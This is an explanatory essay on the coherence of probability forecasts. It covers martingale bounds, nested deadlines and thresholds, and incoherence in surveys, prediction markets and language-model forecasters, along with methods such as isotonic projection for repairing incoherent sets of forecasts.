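The bound X(0)/L does not apply to benchmark scores or training compute, because they trend upwards and are not martingales. In early 2026 the best score on FrontierMath's hardest tier was 38%. The bound would have capped the chance of reaching 80% that year at 38/80, or 47.5%, but only by assuming that the expected future score equals the present one. A forecast of 90% would have been coherent, and in June a model scored 88% on the revised version of the test.

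The bound from the end-of-period distribution is more robust, because it takes the trend into account. If the quantity is expected to rise further after it crosses L, the last term in the path inequality is negative, as it is with jumps, so the upper bound still holds. But it becomes uninformative once the expected final value is at or above L, because the slice of futures with an average of L is then the whole distribution and the bound is 100%. The lower bound for continuous martingales and the factor of two both fail under an upward trend. A record quantity, such as the best score to date, doesn't need such a bound, because it is as likely to reach a level as to end at or above it.

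A tendency to fall after a crossing can also break the upper bound. This may happen with new leaders on Arena, whose first scores tend to slip. Suppose a model is certain to enter at 1530 and settle at 1520. Forecasts of 100% for reaching 1530 and 0% for ending at or above it are then coherent. Applying the martingale bound here would wrongly assume that the rating is not expected to change after the model enters.

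### How far a forecast should move

A coherent forecaster's probability for a fixed event is a martingale, whatever the subject, as long as the forecaster expects to learn from evidence in the normal way. If you put a milestone at 20% today and expect to put it at 30% next week, you already have a reason to say 30%. *Efficient probability sequences* (Regnier, 2014) proves this for an "efficient" series of forecasts, one that nobody can improve by using only the earlier forecasts in the series. In such a series, the expected revision is always zero, and past revisions do not help to predict the next one.

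Doob's inequality then limits how often a forecast should make a large move. If a forecast stands at p, the probability that it reaches a higher value q before the question resolves is at most p/q. A forecast at 20% therefore has at most a 25% chance (20/80) of reaching 80%. This is because the event has at least an 80% chance of happening once the forecast reaches 80%. If the forecast had a 40% chance of getting there, the event would already have at least a 32% chance (40% × 80%), which contradicts the forecast of 20%.

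At most a quarter of 20% forecasts should reach 80%, and at most a fifth of those should then prove wrong, so a 20% forecast should rise to 80% and then prove wrong at most 5% of the time. The same reasoning applies to falls. A 20% forecast that an event will happen is an 80% forecast that it won't. If the first drops to 5%, the second rises to 95%, and the chance of that is at most 80/95, or 84%.

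A forecast with a deadline can fall week after week while nothing happens without violating the rule, because a small chance of a large rise balances the likely small fall. For example, the mid-May prices for a rating of 1550 implied a 15% chance that the December forecast would rise from 32% to 100% by the end of September, and an 85% chance that it would fall to 20%. The average is 0.15 × 100% + 0.85 × 20% = 32%, which equals the mid-May forecast.

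A single sharp rise in a forecast proves little. Regnier reproduces the US National Hurricane Center's forecasts of tropical-storm winds in New York City on 29 October 2012, as Hurricane Sandy approached. The forecasts rose from 14% to 31%, 42%, 80% and 92% on successive days, and the winds did occur. A forecast of 14% should reach 80% at most 17.5% of the time, which is uncommon but hardly suspicious. But if half of a forecaster's 14% forecasts reached 80%, either the early numbers were too low or the later ones were too high. With enough forecasts, anyone can make this check without waiting for the outcomes.

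The forecasts must all be about the same event. "A model reaches 1550 by 31 December" is a fixed event, but "a model reaches 1550 within the next six months" is a new event each day, and a coherent forecaster may expect its probability to rise. Regnier draws the same distinction between forecasts for one day and forecasts that always look two days ahead. The limit is only approximate for market prices, which can have a small predictable trend if traders want compensation for risk or for tying up money.

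## How often people, markets and language models break the rules

In a survey of older people in India, about a quarter of respondents broke the ordering rule for deadlines. Interviewers asked how likely they were to die within one, five and ten years. Anyone who dies within one year also dies within five, so the answers should never fall as the period gets longer. *Eliciting Survival Expectations of the Elderly in Low-Income Countries* reports that 26% of respondents gave a higher probability for one year than for five, 22% gave a higher probability for five years than for ten, and 27% gave a higher probability for one year than for ten.

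The respondents looked sensible as a group, with the share who felt certain to survive falling from 24% for one year to 14% for ten. But averages can be in the right order even when many individuals' answers are not. Respondents also often answered 50%, which can mean that a person has no idea. Someone who puts 60% on dying within five years, then answers 50% for ten years because they have no idea, has given incoherent forecasts.

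### Forecasters and the time window

The Good Judgment Project, a research programme that ran forecasting tournaments, tested whether regular forecasters pay attention to the deadline. In one experiment, the psychologist Barbara Mellers and her colleagues asked how likely Bashar al-Assad's regime in Syria was to fall. One randomly chosen group gave a probability for the next three months, and another for the next six. The researchers tested ordinary participants and "superforecasters", the most accurate people in the project, separately.

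| Forecasters | Fall within 3 months | Fall within 6 months | Implied chance of a fall in months 4 to 6, if the regime lasts 3 | 6-month figure if the hazard were constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 40% | 41% | 2% | 64% |
| Superforecasters | 15% | 24% | 11% | 28% |

Neither pair of numbers breaks the ordering rule. The ordinary forecasters' 40% and 41% are coherent, but the small increase mistakenly implies that a regime with a 40% chance of falling in one quarter has almost no chance of falling in the next. The superforecasters' numbers were close to what a constant hazard would give, although none of them saw both versions of the question.

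Daniel Kahneman had predicted that forecasters would neglect the period, by analogy with experiments in which people valued saving 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 birds about equally. On this account, forecasters weigh the arguments for and against the regime's fall, arrive at a number, and never use the deadline. In a 2015 class that Edge published, Philip Tetlock, who led the project with Mellers, compared this with rating a deadly flood caused by an earthquake and a burst dam as likelier than a deadly flood from any cause. (Tetlock gave the periods in the Assad experiment as six and twelve months, but the published figures are for three and six.)

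The Assad question is an extreme case. In the project's other experiments of this kind, ordinary forecasters gave higher probabilities for longer periods, though the difference was too small. Each forecaster answered for only one period, so the experiments don't show how many were incoherent. Someone who ignored the period completely, and whose answers varied a little at random, would give the shorter period the higher probability about half the time.

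In October 2022 seven people from Samotsvety, a group of experienced forecasters, estimated several nuclear risks from the war in Ukraine, some of them for both a month and a year. A reader divided each person's monthly probability by the same person's yearly one. For nuclear conflict spreading beyond Ukraine after a first use there, the ratios were 7%, 9%, 50%, 60%, 75%, 75% and 100%. None is above 100%, so all seven obeyed the ordering rule. The reader still thought the two lowest ratios were implausible, because escalation would probably come quickly if it came at all.

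A constant hazard, the usual default assumption, produces roughly those two ratios, the numbers that the reader found hardest to believe. If the yearly probability is small, one month should account for about a twelfth of it, or 8%. A member of the group replied that fighting might freeze after a first nuclear strike, which would offset some of the early danger. That defence is reasonable, and such complaints depend heavily on beliefs about the subject. For a strike on London, three of the seven gave the same probability for the first month as for the whole year, which leaves nothing for the other eleven months, though rounding may explain some of this.

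The reader also compared each forecaster's direct estimate of a nuclear strike on London that month with the product of their estimates for the steps leading up to it. In four cases the direct estimate was between 8 and 48 times as large. The two figures cover somewhat different periods and routes to a strike, so the gap is not strictly a contradiction either, but a factor of 48 is hard to defend. A third check looked for answers far from everyone else's. Four of the seven forecasters failed at least two of the three checks. Members of the group partly blamed how fast they had worked, and pointed out that their method of combining forecasts drops the highest and lowest.

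### Surveys of AI researchers

A much larger gap appeared in a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers by Katja Grace and co-authors. The researchers' combined answers gave a 50% probability that by 2047 unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. On a separate question about doing the same for every occupation, the combined answers reached 50% only in 2116, 69 years later. Occupations consist of tasks, so machines that can do every task can also do every occupation, and the occupation milestone should come no later than the task milestone.

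Different respondents answered the two questions, so the gap does not show that any one of them was incoherent. But it is far too wide to have arisen by chance between large, randomly chosen groups. Either many of the researchers would have contradicted themselves if they had answered both questions, or they took an occupation to be more than a set of tasks.

The survey also asked for dates in two ways. Some respondents named the year by which a milestone would have a 10%, 50% or 90% chance of having happened, while others gave the probability for fixed numbers of years ahead. Both formats describe the same curve, so someone who names 20 years as the 50% point should answer 50% when asked about 20 years. Respondents who gave probabilities for fixed years nevertheless tended to imply later dates. Since different groups again saw different wordings, this is evidence that the answers are unstable,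 but it doesn't show how many people broke a rule.

### Nested deadlines and levels in markets

Traders on Polymarket keep deadlines in order much better than the survey respondents in India did. *Whether Is Not When* (Fan, Sun and Zhao, 2026) compares prices once a day within 282 sets of Polymarket questions. Each set covers one geopolitical event with several deadlines, such as "US strikes Iran by...?", like one row of a reach table. A later deadline was priced more than two cents below an earlier one in only 0.6% of the 12,573 daily comparisons, or about 75.

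Some of the 75 cases may not have offered a sure profit, because the researchers used the last trade in each contract from the previous three days, and those trades may have happened at different times. A daily snapshot will also miss most violations that last only minutes, and the two-cent margin leaves out the smallest ones.

Traders who price later deadlines at least as high as earlier ones may still know little about when an event will happen. Fan and colleagues compared the market's forecasts with a version that kept the probability for the last deadline but spread it over time at a constant hazard. The real prices did only slightly better, by a margin small enough to be due to chance. By their measure, about an eighth of the information in the prices was about when an event would happen, and the rest was about whether it would. When traders gave an event less than a 20% chance, their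 prices did worse than the constant hazard. For example, a contract on a US strike on Iran by 28 February 2026 traded near 60 cents on 30 January but had dropped to 7 cents by 27 February, the day before the strike.

Basketball betting prices can be checked for coherence across levels instead of deadlines. A team that wins by at least two points has also won, so a contract on winning by two or more should never cost more than a contract on winning. Cheng, Yang and Zou (2026), in *Arbitrage Analysis in Polymarket NBA Markets*, followed the order books for 173 games and found 290 episodes in which a trader could have locked in a profit from such a pair. All but 11 happened during play, mostly in the final minutes, when one basket can change the odds abruptly. Prices were out of order for only 0.18% of playing time, and the median episode lasted 16 seconds.

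In *Judgment and Decision Making Biases in Prediction Markets*, Strelioff, Stokes and Lee examined 1,552 markets on PredictIt, an older exchange, and found similar lapses, short periods in which a contract on a narrower event cost more than one on a broader event that included it. For example, the contract on Donald Trump winning the 2016 election at times cost more than the one on a Republican winning it. They suggest that news about Trump makes traders think of the Trump contract before the party contract. Slow trading in the party contract would produce the same pattern.

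### Arbitrage among exclusive outcomes

The best-known totals for arbitrage on Polymarket are much larger, but they are weak evidence about threshold ladders. Saguillo estimated that traders made about $39.6 million in markets that closed between April 2024 and April 2025. About $29 million came from sets of mutually exclusive outcomes, such as the candidates in an election, whose prices should sum to $1. Another $10.6 million came from buying or selling both "Yes" and "No" on a single question. Trades across separate but logically linked markets brought in only about $95,000.

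The last figure can't be used to estimate how rare ladder violations are, because the search for linked markets covered only pairs with the same end date and so excluded nested deadlines. The search ended with 13 pairs, all about the 2024 US election.

Gebele and colleagues put the total at only $1.12 million, and at $291,000 when they restricted their method to the period Saguillo had studied. Most of the difference comes from what each study counted. Saguillo grouped a trader's purchases within about an hour, so someone who bought "Yes", watched the price move and then bought "No" could appear to have made a risk-free trade. Gebele and colleagues required the purchases to come within about ten seconds of a conversion, or to complete a full set of outcomes within ten minutes. They also left out trades in "Yes" and "No" on one question, because Polymarket shows both as two views of the same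 order book. In a week of data they found only 20 isolated mismatches between the views, all apparently glitches in the data feed. The $10.6 million is therefore hard to accept as arbitrage in the strict sense.

Gebele and colleagues' most useful result for ladders is that violations were far more common in the direction that traders could not exploit through Polymarket's early conversion of "No" contracts, which works only one way. In the order books from April and May 2026, they found 36 episodes of mispricing that traders could exploit through the conversion and 2,098 that they could not. An older sample, from before the conversion existed, had similar numbers in both directions. The samples cover different periods and trading systems, so they don't prove that the conversion caused the difference, but the contrast is very large. More than half of the episodes in their analysis of durations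 lasted at least 50 minutes.

### Why wrong prices last

A trader will correct a wrong price only if the profit covers the costs. Fees can't explain the mispricing that Saguillo measured, because Polymarket charged no trading fee at the time. They mattered more on PredictIt, where Strelioff and colleagues found that sets of prices summing to more than $1 seldom guaranteed a profit after fees and the gap between bids and asks.

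Thin order books limit the profit even when a trade is free. Cheng and colleagues found that in 77% of the basketball episodes, the available offers capped the trade at an average of about 15 pairs of contracts. At the median return of 1%, that trade gains around 15 cents. The trader also has to buy the two contracts separately, and the price of one may change before its order goes through.

The main cost of trading on distant deadlines is locked-up capital. Gebele and Matthes (2026), in *When Certainty Is Not Worth It*, describe a Polymarket contract on Jesus Christ returning in 2025. For months, "No" cost about 96 cents. A buyer could expect a return of roughly 4.2%, but had to leave the money on the exchange for most of the year. They estimate from the prices of near-certain contracts that traders wanted between about 3% and 7% a year for tying up money, depending on the method. A two-cent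 violation with six months to run returns about 4% a year, so it may not be worth trading on.

How long a trader waits to be paid depends on which rule the prices break. Suppose "Yes" costs more for an earlier deadline than for a later one, and a trader buys "No" on the earlier and "Yes" on the later. If the event happens before the earlier deadline, the "Yes" contract pays then. If it doesn't, the "No" contract pays at the earlier deadline. Either way, the trader gets at least a dollar by the earlier deadline. With two levels and one deadline, the trader may have to wait until that deadline. Mistakes across deadlines should therefore be cheaper to correct than mistakes across levels, which may help explain why Fan and colleagues found so few mistakes across deadlines.

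Locked capital also distorts prices that are in the right order. If a "No" that is practically certain to pay out costs 96 cents, the matching "Yes" costs about 4 cents. Contracts on very high levels can all end up near such a floor, which overstates the chance of reaching one level after the level below it. At the top of the range that Gebele and Matthes estimate, the floor in the mid-May Arena ladder for December would have been about 4 cents. Correcting for it lowers the implied chance of reaching 1700 after 1650 only from 91% to 86%, so the discount explains little of that strangely high figure.

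Exchanges can reduce the problem by paying interest. Kalshi pays interest on money traders have committed, and near-certain contracts trade closer to a dollar there than on Polymarket. The exchanges differ in many other ways, so this is only weak evidence that interest helps.

### Language models

Common tests of language models as forecasters can easily miss ordering errors. Fan and colleagues point out that these benchmarks score forecasts, or simulated trades, on one Polymarket contract at a time. Suppose one model gives an event a 30% chance by March and a 20% chance by June, which is incoherent, and another gives 20% and 30%. Under the squared rule, their total penalties differ only if the event happens between the two deadlines. In that case, the first model's penalty is 0.73 and the second's is 0.53. Since most events in these markets don't happen, a benchmark may contain few cases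 that would reveal the error.

A direct test would compare a model's answers for several deadlines, without waiting for outcomes. If all the deadlines appear in one prompt, the model can put its answers in order, as a person can with a list. If each deadline appears in a new conversation, the test is closer to the Assad experiment, except that the same forecaster answers every version. Models can also give different answers to the same question on different runs, so a single pair in the wrong order may be noise. Asking each question many times and comparing the averages would separate that noise from real neglect of the deadline, but it would hide how often a user who asks each question once gets an incoherent pair. A useful test would report both the averages and how often single pairs are incoherent. The next section discusses broader studies of the consistency of model forecasts by Paleka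 and colleagues and by the company FutureSearch.

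## Measuring and repairing an incoherent set of forecasts

Two forecasts of nested events fail the ordering rule whether they are out of order by one percentage point or by forty. Comparing forecasters therefore requires a measure of how badly each set of forecasts fails, and anyone who wants to use a failing set needs better numbers to replace it.

### The profit a trader can guarantee

The simplest measure is how far the harder milestone's probability exceeds the easier one's. The exam forecaster who gave 30% to the harder milestone and 20% to the easier one loses at least $10 on each pair of $100 contracts. But a bettor could trade the same pair a thousand times, so the total sure loss has no limit. This measure also counts a ten-point gap near 50% and a ten-point gap near zero as equally bad.

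*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) avoids both problems by treating the forecaster's probabilities as the opening prices of a logarithmic market maker, a dealer whose prices move as people trade. A trader who moves a price from p₀ to p ends up with ln(p/p₀) dollars if the event happens and ln((1 − p)/(1 − p₀)) dollars if it doesn't, where a negative amount is a loss. The arbitrage metric is the largest profit the trader can guarantee, which is zero if the forecasts are coherent.

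Let a be the probability of the harder event and b the probability of the easier one, with a above b. Suppose the trader moves both prices to the same value p. The total profit is

- 2 ln(1 − p) − ln((1 − a)(1 − b)) if neither event happens;
- 2 ln p − ln(ab) if both happen;
- ln((1 − p)/(1 − a)) + ln(p/b) if only the easier one happens.

Raising p lowers the profit if neither event happens and increases it if both do. The smaller of these two profits is therefore greatest when they are equal, which requires

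p/(1 − p) = √(ab / ((1 − a)(1 − b))).

Putting this p back into either expression gives

guaranteed profit = −2 ln(√(ab) + √((1 − a)(1 − b))).

If only the easier event happens, the trader earns more than this. The new price lies between b and a, so the trader has lowered the price of the harder event, which didn't happen, and raised the price of the easier one, which did.

The trader can't guarantee a larger profit by using two different prices. If both events happen with probability p and otherwise neither does, the trader's expected profit is highest with both prices at p, because the logarithmic rule is proper. This maximum equals the guaranteed profit above, and no strategy can guarantee more than its expected profit.

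For the exam pair, √0.06 + √0.56 is 0.9933, and the metric is 0.0135. The trader moves both prices to 24.7% and makes about 1.3 cents if both milestones happen or neither does, and 28 cents if only the December one happens. (Paleka and colleagues derive the formula for two wordings of the same question and compute the metric for implications numerically. The two cases coincide whenever a is above b.)

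| Harder event | Easier event | Plain difference | Arbitrage metric |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 50% | 1 point | 0.0001 |
| 12% | 10% | 2 points | 0.0010 |
| 55% | 45% | 10 points | 0.0101 |
| 30% | 20% | 10 points | 0.0135 |
| 11% | 1% | 10 points | 0.0571 |
| 64% | 43% | 21 points | 0.0453 |

The last row shows the prices Polymarket displayed in July for ratings of 1520 and 1510 by December. The arbitrage metric is smaller for that 21-point error than for the ten-point error in the row above. When a and b are close together, the metric is roughly (a − b)²/(4m(1 − m)), where m is their midpoint. Doubling the gap therefore quadruples the metric, and the same gap gives a larger value near 0% or 100%.

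### How much disorder to tolerate

Paleka and colleagues count a check as failed when the metric is 0.01 or more. They chose this cutoff to match the inconsistency of giving one party a 50% chance of winning a US presidential election and the other 60%. The exam pair narrowly fails.

The line allows for noise, such as variation in a language model's answers between runs. An election model may give a candidate 48% on one run and 50% on the next, and that difference isn't a good reason to discard the model.

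Their other measure accounts for noise directly. It assumes a forecaster who estimates each probability by simulating the future 400 times and counting how often the event happens, with fresh simulations for every question. The measure compares the gap between the two answers with the gap that chance would produce in these counts, and the pair fails if the gap is more than 2.58 standard deviations. The exam pair is out of order by about 3.3 standard deviations, so it fails. The figure of 400 only sets how strict the test is and isn't an estimate of how noisy any real forecaster is.

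A pair at 12% and 10% passes both tests but is still incoherent. The tolerance makes sense for judging a forecaster from hundreds of separate answers. It is a poor excuse for publishing two probabilities in the wrong order when the forecaster wrote the whole threshold ladder at one sitting and could see all the numbers.

### Moving to the nearest coherent set

Another measure of incoherence is the straight-line distance from a list of probabilities to the nearest coherent list, which Kotawala (2026) uses in *Locally Coherent, Globally Incoherent*. In one example, four separate language-model components each gave the probability that a particular sector would produce the largest stock-market debut of an American AI startup in 2026. The sectors covered every possibility, so the probabilities should have summed to 100%, but they summed to 250%. The distance to the nearest coherent list was about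 0.75. Each component gave only one of the probabilities, so none was incoherent on its own.

Replacing the forecasts with the nearest coherent ones by this measure repairs the incoherence. Mathematicians call this projection. For the exam pair, the nearest coherent forecasts are 25% and 25%.

For a threshold ladder, the calculation is known as isotonic regression, and a simple method called pooling adjacent violators solves it:

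1. Start at the lowest level and work upwards.
2. If a level has a higher probability than the one below it, replace both with their average and treat them as one block.
3. If the new block is now out of order with a neighbouring level or block, merge them too, using the average of all the original numbers in them.
4. Stop when nothing is out of order.

Suppose the probabilities for five rising levels are 40%, 18%, 20%, 25% and 9%. The 18 and 20 are out of order, so both become their average, 19. The 25 is above 19, so all three become 21, the average of 18, 20 and 25. The repaired forecasts are 40, 21, 21, 21 and 9. A simpler repair would cap each number at the one before it and give 40, 18, 18, 18 and 9, but this treats only the higher levels' forecasts as wrong and moves the forecasts further in total. According to *Omnipredicting Single-Index Models with Multi-Index Models* (2024), the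 averaging method dates to 1955 and runs in time proportional to the length of the list.

A reach table has to be in order along its rows as well as down its columns. *Bivariate Isotonic Regression by Dynamic Programming* (Fernandes, 2026) describes the classic solution, which Dykstra and Robertson published in 1982. It pools the rows, then the columns, then the rows again, until the numbers settle. Before each new pass over the columns, the method has to undo the changes from the previous pass over the columns, and likewise for the rows. Otherwise it can stop at a coherent table that isn't the nearest one to the original.

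Here is an invented table with two errors:

| Level | By September | By December | Repaired, September | Repaired, December |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1550 | 20% | 14% | 17% | 17% |
| 1600 | 8% | 16% | 8% | 16% |

The 14% is too low for both its row and its column. Replacing the 14% and the 20% with their average, 17%, fixes both errors, because 17% is also above the 16% for the harder level. Someone who started with the December column and never undid an earlier change would replace the 14% and 16% with 15% each, then average the 20% and the new 15%. The resulting table, 17.5%, 17.5%, 8% and 15%, is coherent, but it changes the 16% unnecessarily.

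It is safer to leave blank cells out of the distance and keep only the ordering constraints that pass through them. In an example about baseball salaries, Fernandes fills the gaps in a table by copying the last known value along the row or column. With forecasts, the copied numbers would be treated as real forecasts and affect how the others are adjusted.

### Why the repaired set always scores better

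In mid-May the December prices for Arena ratings of 1650 and 1700 were 11% and 10%. Projection leaves these prices unchanged because the higher rating has the lower price. If they had been 10% and 12%, pooling would have moved both to 11%. The table gives the total penalty under the squared rule.

| What happens | Penalty at 10% and 12% | Penalty at 11% and 11% | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither level reached | 0.0244 | 0.0242 | 0.0002 |
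| Only 1650 reached | 0.8244 | 0.8042 | 0.0202 |
| Both reached | 1.5844 | 1.5842 | 0.0002 |

The repaired pair does better in every case, for a geometric reason. A pair of forecasts can be plotted as a point, with the probability of 1650 on one axis and the probability of 1700 on the other. The possible outcomes are the points (0, 0), (1, 0) and (1, 1). Coherent forecasts fill the triangle with these corners, and the squared penalty is the squared distance from the forecast to the outcome that occurs. An incoherent forecast lies outside the triangle. Moving it to the nearest point of the triangle reduces its squared distance to every corner by at least the square of the distance moved. Here that square is 0.01² + 0.01², or 0.0002, which is the smallest improvement in the table.

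The theorem of Predd and colleagues extends this argument to any set of events and any continuous proper scoring rule. Each rule measures distance differently, so each has its own nearest coherent forecast. Under the logarithmic rule, the repaired exam forecast is 24.7% for both milestones, which is the price the trader chose above. The arbitrage metric is therefore also the largest improvement in logarithmic score that a repair can guarantee. Later work, such as *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Domination Results for Proper Scoring Rules* (2021), examines how far the conditions on the rule can be relaxed.

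Some condition is needed. Absolute error isn't a proper rule, and a repair that minimises it uses medians instead of averages. It would change the 18, 20 and 25 in the five-level ladder above to 20 each. If all three levels were then reached, their total squared penalty would rise from 1.875 to 1.92. Changing them to their average, 21, would instead lower the penalty to 1.872.

The theorem guarantees only that the repaired forecasts will score better than the originals, which may have been very poor. If a forecaster gives 2% to one level and 3% to a harder one, and a new model then passes both, the repaired forecast of 2.5% for each is still very poor. The guaranteed gain is also tiny for small violations. For the pair at 10% and 12%, it averages 0.0001 per question, far too little to notice in practice.

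As with the exam pair, the guarantee also applies only to the total, not to any single question.

Finally, the questions' resolutions must be nested too, so that a "yes" at 1700 implies a "yes" at 1650. Suppose a judge counts a late result for the 1700 question after closing the 1650 question as "no". The repaired pair then has a higher penalty (0.804) than the original pair (0.784). Kotawala found that projection clearly improved scores for three kinds of logical relation but only marginally for "A or B" questions, and attributes the small improvement to a few questions whose recorded answers were logically inconsistent.

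### Giving some forecasts more weight

Plain projection treats every number as equally reliable, which is often wrong. One contract may have traded heavily that morning while a neighbouring contract still has an old price. A forecaster may have spent a day on one question and ten seconds on the next.

The remedy is to give each cell a weight and minimise the weighted sum of squared changes. Pooling then uses weighted averages. If the 10% for 1650 deserves three times the weight of the 12% for 1700, both become 10.5%. The theorem still applies, but only to the weighted penalty, so the benefit depends on the weights being right. The unweighted total can now rise. If both levels are reached, it goes from 1.584 to 1.602.

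For a language model that answers each question many times, a sensible weight is the inverse of the variance of its average answer. Weights are harder to choose for markets, where trading volume is a rough guide and the bid-ask spread is a better one. The choice can matter a lot. Equal weights turn the July prices of 64% and 43% into 53.5% for both contracts, but if the 43% was an old quote in an empty order book, the right answer for both was probably much nearer to 64%.

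Weights can also depend on who made the forecast. *Aggregating Large Sets of Probabilistic Forecasts by Weighted Coherent Adjustment* describes a method for combining forecasts from large groups of people who each answer different questions. The method gives more weight to more credible forecasters when it makes the combined forecasts coherent.

### Whether coherent forecasters are more accurate

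The theorem is about a single set of forecasts before and after repair. It doesn't show whether forecasters who make fewer logical errors know more about the world. If they do, coherence could help identify good forecasters years before their questions resolve.

Paleka and colleagues tested this with language models from 2024. They took 242 questions from Manifold and Metaculus and 1,000 that a model had written from news articles. All the questions had known answers that dated from after the models' training. They used these questions to build groups of logically related ones for ten checks, such as an event and its opposite, or an event and another that it implies. They put each question to the model separately, then compared each forecaster's Brier score, the average squared penalty, with how badly it failed the checks.

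| Check | Correlation with Brier score, site questions | Correlation with Brier score, news questions |
|---|---|---|
| One event implies another | 0.51 | 0.21 |
| An event and its opposite | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| "A", "B if A" and "A and B" | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| All ten checks together | 0.62 | 0.49 |

(The figures use the arbitrage metric. A positive correlation means that less coherent forecasters were less accurate.)

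The check on conditional probabilities was the best guide. The implication check, the one that matters for a threshold ladder, was much weaker. It may be too easy to pass, because a model can give a harder event a lower probability without estimating either probability well.

The study covered at most 14 forecasters, several of them built on the same model, so a correlation of 0.5 could easily be due to chance. General ability could also explain the correlation, since better models are better at most things. The forecasters' error rates on a general knowledge exam correlated with their Brier scores at 0.55 and 0.38, not far below the 0.62 and 0.49 for all the consistency checks together.

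Newer models seem to make fewer obvious errors, at least when the related outcomes belong to one event. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) reports that most of the models it tested did very well on chains of outcomes in which one implies the next. But *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, 2026) reports ordering errors across separate questions from a forecaster that could search the news and was built on GPT-5.1, a late-2025 model.

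FutureSearch's *The best forecasters agree with themselves* describes a test of the company's own method that went beyond logical errors. Suppose an agent gives an 8% chance that Russia invades a European country other than Ukraine, and a 7% chance that it invades Austria. These forecasts are coherent, but they imply an 88% chance that Austria will be among the targets if Russia invades any such country, which is absurd. The complaint about the 91% step between Arena ratings is of the same kind. Projection would leave both forecasts unchanged, but a sensible person would raise the 8% a little and cut the 7% a lot.

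FutureSearch had a language model look for such problems among related questions and revise the forecasts. It measured inconsistency by how far the revision moved each forecast on average, in percentage points. The test used nine forecasting agents and 1,430 yes-or-no questions from its own benchmark. Epoch AI's *BTF-3* explains that agents in this benchmark research events that have already happened, using a frozen copy of the internet so that they can't look up the answers.

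The most consistent agent, built on Claude Opus 5, needed 0.96 points of revision per question and was the most accurate. The least consistent, built on Claude Sonnet 5, needed 2.04 points and was the least accurate. Across all nine agents, the rank correlation between consistency and accuracy was 0.85. The consistency measure could distinguish 26 of the 36 pairs of agents, compared with 22 for Brier scores.

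This result is stronger than the one from 2024, but it may not be entirely about consistency. The reviewing model's changes can also reflect what it has learned about Russia and Austria. If it forecasts well, the agents whose answers it changes most will tend to be less accurate, whether or not their answers fit together. A useful control would have the same model revise each forecast without seeing any related questions. If the points moved in that test predicted accuracy equally well, the result would have little to do with consistency. The arbitrage metric predicts accuracy less well, but it depends only on the forecaster's own numbers and the logical relations between the questions.

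### Why one repair failed and another worked

Paleka and colleagues also tried to use their metric to improve forecasts, with a method called ArbitrageForecaster. Given a question, it generates a related one, asks the same model both questions, and returns the price the imaginary trader would choose. They tested it with GPT-4o mini on a few of the ten checks, repeating the process up to four times.

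The method made the model more coherent on the check it used. When that check compared questions with their opposites, the failure rate fell from 43% to 9% after four rounds. But the failure rate on "A and B" questions rose from 20% to 65%, and the Brier score on the news questions worsened from 0.185 to 0.201. Using paraphrases instead improved the Brier score to about 0.175. The researchers concluded that the method did not reliably improve accuracy or coherence on the checks it hadn't used.

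FutureSearch's *The shared world model behind every forecast* reports the opposite. Its revisions improved the Brier scores of all nine agents, by between 0.0003 and 0.0031, and four of the gains were statistically significant. The less consistent agents gained the most. Most questions had no related questions to compare with, so their forecasts were not revised. The forecasts that were revised improved by 0.0048 on average.

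ArbitrageForecaster's failure doesn't contradict the theorem, because the theorem covers the total penalty on all the related questions, and the researchers scored only the original one. Suppose a model gives a good answer to "Will X happen?" and a poor one to "Will X fail to happen?" Combining them improves the total but makes the good answer worse. This probably happened when questions were combined with their opposites. Combining paraphrases averages several attempts at the same question, which usually helps by reducing noise.

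The two methods also used different information. ArbitrageForecaster prompted a small model with an extra question and combined the answers with a fixed formula. FutureSearch's agents had spent several minutes researching each of the related questions, so evidence an agent found for one question could improve its answer to another. The reviewing model could also judge which of two conflicting numbers was wrong, which a formula based only on the numbers cannot do.

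Yuan and colleagues provide the best evidence on this point because they compared several repairs of the same forecasts. They generated related questions for each original question, including nested chains. They collected the forecaster's answers and written reasoning, trained a small language model to revise the answers together, and scored the results on 1,587 later questions.

| Method | Change in Brier score | Change in ordering violations |
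|---|---|---|
| Trained model that reads the reasoning | −9.3% | −83% |
| Average of ten runs on the same question | −6.6% | −53% |
| Projection onto the coherent set | −2.8% | −100% |
| Language model without this training | +4.0% | −100% |

(A fall in the Brier score is an improvement.)

When the researchers withheld the written reasoning from the trained model, its improvement shrank from 9.3% to 2.7%, about the same as for projection. Most of the benefit therefore came from the reasons behind the forecasts. Averaging ten runs recovered about two-thirds as much, so a good deal of the benefit may also be available without any logic. Pasting a table of forecasts into a chatbot and asking for a tidier one may make them less accurate, as the repair in the last row did even though it ordered them perfectly. FutureSearch's success must then depend on details of its procedure or on a stronger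 reviewing model, but outsiders have not yet tested which.

The trained model left about a sixth of the ordering violations in place. Someone who needs a fully coherent table can apply projection afterwards, which now requires only small changes to the forecasts.

### Weighting people by their coherence

With a group of human forecasters, an organiser can repair each person's answers and also give more weight to the people whose answers needed less repair.

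Collins, Mandel and colleagues, in *The Wisdom of the Coherent*, reanalysed an experiment in which 58 students judged statements on 60 topics. One set asked for the probability that Neil Armstrong was the first man on the moon, that Buzz Aldrin was, and that one or the other was. The last probability should equal the sum of the other two. The researchers replaced each person's answers with the nearest coherent set, recorded the distance d between the two, and averaged the repaired answers with weights that shrink as d grows. One of their weighting formulas is e^(−βd), in which a larger β gives incoherent answers less weight. With β at 10, a person whose answers moved by 0.2 gets about 14% of the weight of someone whose answers were already coherent. If the coherent person says 70% and the other says 40%, the weighted average is 66%, compared with a plain average of 55%.

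In the best case, weighting cut the average absolute error by 21.4% compared with a plain average of the repaired answers. That figure probably overstates the benefit, because strong weighting tended to favour people who were coherent and certain, and absolute error rewards certainty. For example, someone who believes an event is 60% likely minimises their expected absolute error by saying 100%. The original study of the same data, *Probabilistic Coherence Weighting for Optimizing Expert Forecasts*, used the squared rule and reported that repair and weighting together improved on a plain average by up to 30%.

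The weighting worked better when the related statements were far apart. Some students judged all the statements on a topic in a row, while others went through all the other topics before returning to the same one. The second group found it harder to stay coherent, which made their coherence more informative. Students who see the related statements together can make their probabilities add up without knowing the answer. When the statements are an hour apart, someone who knows that Armstrong was first will still give matching answers, but someone who is guessing will match only by luck or by a habit such as always answering 50%.

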